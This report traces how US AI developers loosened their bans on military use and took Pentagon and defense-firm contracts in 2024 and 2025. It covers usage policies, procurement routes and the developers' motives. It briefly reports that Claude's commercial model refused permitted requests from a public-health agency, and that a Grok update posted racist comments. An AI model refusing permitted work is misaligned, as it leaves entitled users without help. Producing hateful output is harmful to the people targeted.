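# Frontier AI Developers' Turn Toward National-Security Partnerships, 2024–2025, and What Followed

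## How does the US military come to use a commercial AI model?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In 2024 and 2025, the leading developers dropped or narrowed their bans on military use and took contracts from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). They also partnered with defense firms such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. In 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company refused its terms, and the dispute went to court.

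A developer sells access to a model, a program that takes a request in ordinary language and returns an answer, a draft or a piece of software. Newer "agentic" versions can also carry out a series of actions on the user's behalf. Some customers use the developer's own app. Others connect their software to the model directly, or buy access through a cloud company or a reseller.

One model can serve both office clerks and intelligence analysts because much of the work in both jobs consists of reading more text than anyone has time for and picking out what matters. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), the Army has used generative AI to draft purchasing documents and to turn presidential orders for arms transfers to Ukraine into entries in its equipment-tracking system. In June 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial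 Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI a single award covering both back-office functions and frontline operations. The models also make the same mistakes for both kinds of user, and the Marine Corps told its people in 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs".

### What a usage policy does

Unlike the maker of a missile guidance system, the developer of a general-purpose model mostly doesn't know what buyers will do with it, so developers write usage policies that state what customers may and may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits using the company's products to develop weapons or to operate weapons' targeting functions. It applies to direct customers and to people who reach the model through a cloud provider or inside another firm's product.

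The contract gives the policy its legal force. An older set of Anthropic commercial terms incorporates the policy by reference and lets the company update it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, treats them as legally binding restrictions and describes how hard they are to enforce.

A usage policy is a promise by the customer and does not itself block prohibited requests. If a user breaks it, the model may still answer. If the developer's monitoring later detects the breach, the developer can warn the user, limit the account or close it. Requests can be blocked in the moment by the safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring that the developer runs around the model) and by the model's own trained refusals. What these block may not match what the policy prohibits. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not necessarily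 mean they have violated the policy, and a prohibited request can pass every filter.

The developer also relies on government customers to tell it how they use the model. Anthropic's terms for public agencies that buy through a reseller require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for this information. Anthropic's public usage policy is only a rough guide to what any agency has agreed to, because Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers when it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

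### Two routes to the Pentagon

The simpler route is a direct agreement between the developer and the Pentagon. The CDAO signed one with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI the following month. OpenAI later reached another agreement, for classified systems, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

On the other route, a different company, such as a cloud provider or a prime contractor like Palantir, holds the government contract and supplies the model as part of what it delivers. Anthropic's model, Claude, reached the military by both routes at once. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's own agreement with the CDAO and, separately, the use of Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In a more routine version, an agency turns on an AI feature, such as Microsoft's Copilot, in office software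 it already licenses, and the terms of the existing license carry over.

How the military obtains a model determines what each party has promised the others. Under a direct agreement, the Pentagon answers to the developer for how it uses the model. When the model is part of a prime contractor's platform, the developer's contract is with the prime contractor, whose own contract with the Pentagon may have different terms. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that in that case the terms a developer negotiated with the Pentagon itself may not cover everything the military does with its model.

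Most federal contracts fall under a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under its rules for commercial products, an agency buys on commercial terms, with the seller's usage policy as the starting point. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree, often for more money. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman argues that the public dispute over whether a company may restrict the military at all rests on a misunderstanding, because contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. She is right about the law, but the default terms offer a company little protection if the government is determined to negotiate them away.

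### Prototype agreements and contract ceilings

The CDAO's 2025 awards bypassed that rulebook because they were "other transaction agreements" for prototypes, a form of contract that Congress first allowed in 1989 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later opened to the whole department. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the parties as starting from a blank sheet of paper. The standard clauses do not apply, so the seller's usage policy and the government's usual rights apply only if the two sides write them into the agreement.

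The Pentagon likes these agreements because they attract companies that will not accept its accounting rules and paperwork. Its commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for projects on the department's software-buying track. GAO sees weaker oversight as a drawback, particularly oversight of contractors' costs. It also found that the Pentagon could not tell how many of its prototypes had led to production, because it did not track the standard contracts that followed them.

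A prototype agreement can matter more than its size suggests because it can lead to production work without a new competition. The Pentagon may give the same company that work if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds.

The headline figure of $200 million for each of the four 2025 awards is a contract ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement. The amount it has legally committed, or "obligated", is a separate figure. When the CDAO signed with OpenAI, it obligated $1,999,998, about one percent of the ceiling. An entry on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract records, still listed $2.0 million in total obligations when it was last modified on 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had raised the agreement's recorded value by one dollar and extended it by a year, to June 2027.

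Breaking Defense had contrasted the award's one-year schedule with other big Pentagon technology deals, in which a large headline figure is spread over many years and only a small part of it is guaranteed. On the later record, the OpenAI agreement looks much like those deals, though that entry would not include any money OpenAI may earn from the military under other contracts. The $200 million is the amount the Pentagon is permitted to spend under the contract. Breaking Defense gave the same caution about all four awards in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, noting that the total reaches $800 million only if the CDAO exercises every option.

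### Getting onto classified networks

Even after a developer signs an agreement, the Pentagon must approve the cloud system that runs the model for the kind of data it will handle before an intelligence analyst can use it. The Pentagon grades that data by Impact Level, which combines how sensitive the information is with how much damage its loss or corruption would do. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four levels. The numbering has gaps because DISA folded levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them, as *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (Rice, 2018) explains.

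| Impact Level | Data | Connection | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information | Open internet | Shares a cloud with the general public |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified information | The Pentagon's unclassified network | Strong virtual separation |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national-security systems | The Pentagon's unclassified network | Hardware apart from non-federal systems |
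| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | The Pentagon's Secret network | Hardware apart from non-federal and all unclassified systems |

The move to Level 6 is the biggest change for a developer. All the infrastructure must be dedicated and separate, usually as a close copy of the commercial service, and according to Rice's summary, the provider's staff must be US citizens with Secret clearance. A developer that monitors its ordinary customers from its own offices can't assume it will be able to monitor Level 6 use the same way.

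In May 2026 a War Department release announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 7 most likely covers material above Secret, but DISA's public guide does not define it. The guide goes only as high as Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* also noted that the level above 6 is not specified. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that both levels stop at Secret, but nothing in the guide supports that.

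DISA approves individual services. A service built on another company's approved cloud inherits that cloud's security controls but still needs its own assessment. One attraction of the indirect route is that a young AI company can place its model on infrastructure that a larger firm has already taken through years of security review.

The company itself also needs a clearance to see classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a page from the Pentagon's industrial-security agency, defines a facility clearance as an administrative determination that a company is eligible for such access. A company cannot apply for one. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. The company must be organized and located in the United States, its senior manager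 and security officers must hold clearances, and foreign owners or backers must not have more influence over it than the government considers consistent with the national interest. The government can revoke the clearance later if the company fails to protect classified information or follow the rules. A developer that wants this work therefore accepts some official scrutiny of its managers and investors before any question comes up about how its model will be used.

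### Project Maven

Google backed out of the best-known early attempt to bring a leading AI company into military work. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyze its drone footage with computer vision, software that recognizes things in images. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* lists the tasks as data labeling, video processing, and the detection and classification of objects. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract. Fortune (2018) reported that the deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers in a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

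Fortune (2018) reported in May that Google had told reporters the contract was a test on unclassified images, and that the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Many Google employees objected. Their letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), described a customized surveillance engine that would detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The disagreement was partly about what counts as a weapon. Software that finds a truck in a video does not fire at it, but the same capability could improve the targeting of drone strikes, as Castelino (2018) noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*.

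More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by the time it became public in April 2018, and the count later passed 4,000. About a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract and commit to developing no military technology. On 1 June, Greene told her staff that the contract would run until it expired in March 2019, with no follow-on. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped the decision would prevent a rebellion, and The Washington Times (2018) relayed a report that Greene had conceded this motive in the meeting.

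That same month Google published a set of AI principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- tools for surveillance that breaks international norms;
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognized principles of human rights and international law.

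The employees had asked for more than this. Google finished the contract instead of canceling it, and promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge may not even have ruled out Maven, which by Google's description was an aid to human reviewers. Still, a company with some of the strongest AI research in the world had said publicly that it would not build AI for weapons. The pledge stayed on its website until February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

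Google's pledge limited what the company would design or deploy. That made sense when military AI meant a tool that engineers customized for a military buyer and could decline to make. A general-purpose model exists before the military asks for it, so a developer that wants to refuse military use has to do so through a usage policy, a filter or a contract term.

Google's position in 2018 is the baseline for judging the later change. That change raises three questions. The first is how closely the developers have aligned themselves with the American state, and whether their relationship with it is now like that of defense contractors. The second is how much independence they keep once the military relies on their models, including whether they can refuse a use that the government considers lawful. The third is what other governments, especially China's, conclude when companies that sell worldwide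 also supply the Pentagon.

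## Which bans were dropped and which deals signed in 2024 and 2025?

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Google deleted bans on military use. Anthropic and Meta kept their general usage policies but made exceptions for government users. All four companies sought and took military work, as did xAI, which probably had no ban to drop.

| Developer | Deleted a ban | Made an exception | Took military work |
|---|---|---|---|
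| OpenAI | January 2024 | By October 2025, case by case | With DARPA by January 2024, with the CDAO from June 2025 |
| Anthropic | None reported | From mid-2024 | Through Palantir and Amazon from November 2024 |
| Meta | No | November 2024 | Through defense firms from November 2024 |
| Google | February 2025 | None reported | Before, during and after its weapons pledge |
| xAI | No earlier ban reported | None reported | With the CDAO from July 2025 |

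### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned using the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept broke the story that week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The deletion was part of a rewrite of the whole page, which the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes as an effort to be clearer and to give more guidance on particular services.

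OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, and he declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Within a few days, he added that some national-security uses fit the company's mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA.

On 16 January Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke more frankly in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it excluded work that fitted what OpenAI wanted to see in the world. The company was already helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for software that fixes security flaws automatically, and had held early talks with the government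 about preventing veteran suicide. OpenAI also told The Washington Times (2024) that the old wording had left it unclear whether the DARPA work was allowed.

That is a fair reason to change the rule, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI changed it so much. An exception for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health would have settled the doubt. Deleting the phrase also allowed logistics, planning and most other military work short of using weapons.

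Felix confirmed that OpenAI still prohibited all customers, including the military, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. The statement to The Washington Times also listed communications surveillance as a prohibited use.

Two of the experts The Intercept consulted read the new text differently. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought that changing "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety. Suchman's reading has held up better. The new policy still forbade building weapons, even though that is often lawful, and within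 a year OpenAI was working on air defense with Anduril.

OpenAI's old ban may not have stopped much in practice. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and custom versions of ChatGPT on its site suggested that service members were already using the chatbot to speed up paperwork.

OpenAI later changed its rule again, with much less attention. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, bars "weapons development, procurement, or use" and use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The version in force since 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement to the uses that need approval, and lets OpenAI grant exceptions limited to a named partner, use and set of conditions. After first deleting a ban, OpenAI now has a system of exceptions much like the one Anthropic started with.

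### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's usage policy of 6 June 2024 did not ban military use as such, but it did ban designing, producing or modifying weapons. It also banned "battlefield management applications", which it listed with facial recognition and predictive policing as ways of tracking people without their consent. Police forces could use Claude for little beyond office work and searching for missing persons. The policy also allowed Anthropic to adjust these limits for government customers.

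Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published at about the same time, describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were mild: fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving diplomats early warning of military moves. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

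The exceptions later grew, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon excluded it. It was undisputed that by January 2026 the firms supplying Claude to the Pentagon were working under a policy that allowed intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

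Anthropic could argue that a lawful military cyber operation is not "malicious" and so did not violate the limits it set in 2024. Still, someone who had read only the 2024 announcement would not have expected such an operation. Exceptions to a ban can be harder for outsiders to see than its deletion, which is a real drawback. The Intercept noticed OpenAI's deletion within days because the old and new texts were both public. Anthropic's exceptions were in contracts, and much of what outsiders know about their later scope comes from a lawsuit.

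### Meta's exception for Llama

Meta's Llama models differ from the others because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The Llama 3 license comes with an *Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids uses that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also forbids anything covered by US arms export rules.

On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US government agencies, including defense agencies, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians find faults in aircraft. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for other firms, was adapting Llama for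 planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

A New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, called this an exception to Meta's policy, and Meta's later documents support that description. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) keeps the clause against military use and adds references to the laws on biological and chemical weapons. Military use of Llama therefore still breaks the license unless the user is an agency or contractor with Meta's permission. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page invites government bodies and their partners to write in about prohibited uses, and the company considers each request separately.

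Meta's exception was broader than Anthropic's. Anthropic made its exception for one purpose, intelligence analysis, and kept its weapons ban for the agencies that received it, while Meta exempted a class of users and published no list of things they could not do. Clegg wrote that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully, and pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States and many allies support. Meta would have had trouble enforcing narrower terms because it cannot see what users type into a downloaded model or what the model returns.

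At the time of the announcement, a Meta spokesperson said that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would also get access. In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". Although anyone can download the model, Meta was therefore letting Washington advise it on which foreign militaries had permission to use it.

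### Google removes its pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its AI in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

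In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google presents the change as an update around three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google notes that AI has become a general-purpose technology and refers to global competition. The announcement does not contain the word "weapons", but it calls on companies and democratic governments to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

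Google's 2025 principles keep much of the 2018 document. They still require benefits to substantially outweigh risks, take into account whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something custom, and include international law and human rights as a general standard. Google removed the part that applied regardless of the expected benefits, which included a ban on weapons, so it may now decide that a particular weapons project is worth the risks.

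On paper, Google made the largest change of the four companies, because its principles no longer included any ban on weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic kept written bans on weapons, and Meta kept its ban for everyone without special permission. Google's separate product policies still applied, and the announcement mentions their ban on illegal use.

### Looking for military customers

Google sought military customers without changing its rules. It promised to "actively look for more ways" to help the armed forces outside weapons in the same document that contained its pledge. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge alongside OpenAI. Google was doing enough military work that employees of its DeepMind laboratory signed a protest letter that summer, while the pledge was still in force, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril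 partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

*OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) made the company's search public on 17 October, nine months after the deletion. A week later, on the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published its position. It listed logistics, translation, summarizing documents and the study of civilian harm as work it might take on. Its product-policy and national-security teams would review each proposal, and the ban on developing weapons would stay.

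Anthropic was being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance some months before it announced any defense partnership. According to the court's order, the Pentagon's security agency granted the clearance after 18 months of vetting, before the dispute reached a crisis in late February 2026. The vetting must therefore have begun by August 2024.

### What the developers signed

Most of the early deals were with other companies, and most had no published price. The Pentagon made its own awards later, in the summer of 2025.

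| Date | Parties | Stated scope | Contract ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic with Palantir and Amazon Web Services | Claude inside Palantir's platform for US intelligence and defense agencies, at Impact Level 6 | Not stated |
| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI with Anduril | Models that help defend troops against drones | Not stated |
| 2025 | Meta with Anduril | Wearable devices for soldiers | Not stated |
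| From March 2025 | Anthropic, through partner firms that serve the Pentagon | Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users | Not stated |
| 16 June 2025 | OpenAI with the CDAO | Prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | $200 million |
| 14 July 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the CDAO | Agentic AI for "a variety of mission areas" | $200 million each |
| August 2025 | Anthropic with the General Services Administration | Claude Gov for all three branches of government | Not stated |

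**Claude through Palantir.** Anthropic's first announced defense deal came three days after Meta's change of policy. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* gives the companies' list of tasks for Claude, most of which are also common in civilian businesses: processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents. Only the last sounds military, helping officials decide in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) explains that agencies work in Palantir's software and reach Claude through an Amazon service, on infrastructure that Palantir secures. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with Impact Level 6 accreditation.

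From March 2025 the Pentagon used **Claude Gov**, versions of Claude made for national-security work, again through partner firms. A separate version was useful because the ordinary commercial model could refuse government requests. In 2025 it refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A contract exception does not change a model's trained refusals, so a developer that grants one may also have to supply a different model. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified Pentagon data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5.

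**OpenAI's partnership with Anduril** comes closest to weapons. According to Anduril's press release, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the two companies would improve systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". They planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations, and to combine the models with Lattice, Anduril's software platform. The models would pull together urgent data, reduce human operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of events. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help protect US military personnel.

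OpenAI's policy at that time still barred customers from using its technology to use weapons or destroy property, and responding to an attacking drone often means shooting it down. Helping with that response can be consistent with the policy if the model only informs a person who then decides whether to fire. That defense is reasonable, but it depends on treating the weapon as separate from the system that finds its targets, a separation Suchman had called disingenuous in January, before OpenAI had any such deal. A model trained on one defense company's data for one military task is also closer to a custom product than anything in the Palantir arrangement.

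**Meta and Anduril.** By September 2025 Meta was developing a range of wearables with Anduril, based on its work in augmented and virtual reality. Kaplan called the program the largest of its kind to give US soldiers "enhanced perception and decision-making capabilities". Helping to design equipment for soldiers is more like ordinary defense work than licensing a language model is. Meta was also running a smaller pilot with an Army support command to speed up routine repairs.

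### The Pentagon's awards

OpenAI's June 2025 award was its first formal contract with the Pentagon, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, and its possible uses range from military healthcare to cyber defense. McKay, in *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government*, reported 12 bidders. Because the award was competitive, it could lead straight to production work if the prototypes succeed. This is also the deal for which the January 2024 deletion clearly mattered, because a ban on "military and warfare" would hardly have allowed a contract to develop prototypes for "warfighting".

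Google's award came five months after it removed its pledge, but was less closely tied to that change. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists Google's AI chips, its Agentspace software for AI agents, and access to its data centers in the continental United States. None of these has injury as its principal purpose, so the 2018 pledge would probably have allowed the contract. Google already worked with the Navy and the Air Force, and it had approval to run its cloud on Secret and Top Secret systems. Removing the pledge mattered more for what Google might agree to later than for this contract.

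The July awards had the same ceiling and one-line description, but the companies' offerings differed. Google offered substantial computing infrastructure along with its AI. Anthropic had a two-year agreement to "integrate and optimize" AI across the department. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, used the occasion to launch a government business. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported that xAI planned custom models for national security, some for classified systems, with engineers who held security clearances. The CDAO gave few specifics, and Breaking Defense observed that it did not identify the "mission areas" in its announcement.

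Press coverage suggests that xAI never had a ban on military use, though this is hard to prove. Mathews listed the awkward circumstances of the award. A week earlier, an update had led Grok to post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who owns the company, had spent months cutting federal contracts and had fallen out publicly with President Trump in June. A broken promise to stay out of military work would have belonged on that list, but neither she nor Breaking Defense mentions one. The company was only two years old, founded well after the Maven protests, and had little time to make such a promise.

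### Government-wide purchasing

The last deals of the period were meant to make AI easier for the whole government to buy. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, keeps a schedule of approved products that other agencies can order. xAI joined that schedule in July 2025, on the same day as its Pentagon award. In August Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts.

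These arrangements let agencies buy AI models but did not by themselves commit the Pentagon to a military project. Agencies that bought Claude through a reseller still had to follow Anthropic's usage policy, so civilian offices that did so accepted limits that the company had already relaxed for some intelligence and defense users.

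## Why did the developers change their position?

There are five common explanations. The developers may have believed that democracies had to lead in AI, wanted the Pentagon's business, responded to the government's demand, hoped for political goodwill, or feared being left out once their competitors joined. Most of them probably had several of these motives. The explanations differ on when a company would change its position and what it would turn down, so the order of events helps somewhat in judging them.

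### The argument that democracies must lead

Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post's *Who will control the future of AI?* (July 2024) that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian states would use it to "cement and expand their power". He saw "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he also warned that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could make companies hand over users' data and build new cyberweapons of their own.

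Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more explicit about military power. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", quoted by Tegmark (2024) in *The Hopium Wars*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, so that its adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

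Amodei (2026) explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* why Anthropic supplies defense and intelligence agencies. He argues that each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. He also argues that defending against AI-run drones, cyberattacks or propaganda will take similarly powerful AI. He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country far ahead in AI, because that country might learn to find nuclear submarines. But he says democracies should not use AI in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

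When Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, it wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. OpenAI had published almost the same sentence in October 2024, with "fairness" in place of "equality". The argument was a stock formula by then, so Google's use of it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders thought.

If this conviction drove the changes, one might expect the companies to have stated it at the time. Google did, but the best-known statements of the argument came after the decisions they are supposed to explain. OpenAI deleted its ban six months before Altman's article, and its staff talked then about clearer wording, cybersecurity and veterans. Anthropic announced its exceptions about four months before Amodei's essay. This timing doesn't refute the explanation, because people can hold a view long before they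 publish it.

### Revenue and a foothold

In January 2024, days after OpenAI's deletion became public, The Information offered the simpler explanation that the narrower rule could open up the "lucrative market of defense tech".

Immediate income is a poor explanation for the change. The Pentagon committed very little money at first, and a company that needed income quickly could have sold more easily to other customers.

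The prospect of later business is a more plausible motive than quick profit, because the contracts were small. Prototypes can lead to production work and security approvals are slow, so a developer that expected the military to become a large customer had good reason to start early and accept small contracts. But a developer that cared mainly about helping democracies would have accepted them too, so the size of the contracts doesn't show which of these two motives the developers had.

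OpenAI also had an indirect financial tie to the military. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, noted that Microsoft was a major defense contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and resold OpenAI's software. Microsoft therefore stood to gain if OpenAI's rules no longer deterred military buyers, but this doesn't show that Microsoft asked for the change.

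### Government demand

The Pentagon was interested in generative AI before any of these companies changed its rules. It set up a task force on how to use the technology in August 2023, five months before OpenAI deleted its explicit ban on military use.

President Biden made the invitation formal on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that recent advances in AI have happened mostly outside government and that much of the expertise is in private companies. It warns that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it works with industry to put AI to use. The memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The group then had to recommend simpler procedures, so that companies without experienced contracting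 teams could compete.

OpenAI's national-security position, Meta's exception and Anthropic's partnership with Palantir all came within two weeks of the memorandum. The memorandum may well have influenced the timing of the announcements, but two weeks is very little time to negotiate a deal for classified systems, so the companies had probably made their decisions earlier.

President Trump's AI Action Plan went further in July 2025. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces". Under the plan, the Pentagon is to list work that AI could automate and make successful automation permanent. The plan also recommends agreements with cloud companies that would give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI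 action plan* (2025) highlighted the plan's proposal for a virtual test site for AI and autonomous systems.

The plan cannot explain the turn. It appeared nine days after the last of the four CDAO awards, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all relaxed their rules. It does show that the government kept inviting developers to work with it after the presidency changed parties, which makes it hard to treat the whole turn as deference to Trump.

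Government demand was necessary for the contracts, but it is a weaker explanation for why the companies became willing to sign them. The Pentagon also wanted Google's help in 2018, and Google withdrew.

### Political goodwill

In his article, Altman also asked for strong security to protect the American lead, far more data centers and power plants, a clear policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set norms. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

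In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was harsher in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), saying that Altman's proposals centered on getting more government money and contained no concrete safety measures.

Much of what Altman wanted became policy. Biden's memorandum ordered officials to streamline permits for AI infrastructure, and OpenAI welcomed its attention to chips, power and data centers. Trump's plan added exemptions from environmental review, federal land for data centers, a search for regulations to repeal, and a program to export American AI to allies.

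These benefits went to the whole industry, so a developer could have enjoyed faster permits without doing anything for the Pentagon. Seeking goodwill explains the military work only if companies expected officials to favor those that cooperated or punish those that didn't. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that officials could punish a company, but it is poor evidence of what anyone expected in 2024.

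Anthropic also doesn't fit this explanation well. In 2025 it supported California's AI transparency law while it held a Pentagon agreement and the administration was discouraging state regulation. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he called for binding federal rules like those for aircraft and drugs. Those statements are weaker evidence, because by then Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and had less goodwill to lose.

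### Competition between developers

Each company that began defense work gave the others more reason to follow, since those that stayed out would leave their rivals to gain experience, clearances and influence over how the military used AI. If this pressure was important, the companies should have changed position at around the same time, and they did. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced defense deals or exceptions within a month in late 2024, and Google removed its pledge two months later. However, Biden's memorandum and the November election came in the same few weeks and could also explain the timing.

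Competition is a less convincing explanation of who went first, since neither Anthropic nor Meta had made an exception when OpenAI deleted its ban. The pressure could also be resisted later. Claude was available for Secret-level work from November 2024, but OpenAI left that market to its direct competitor for more than a year and did not reach its own agreement for classified systems until February 2026. OpenAI says it held back because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

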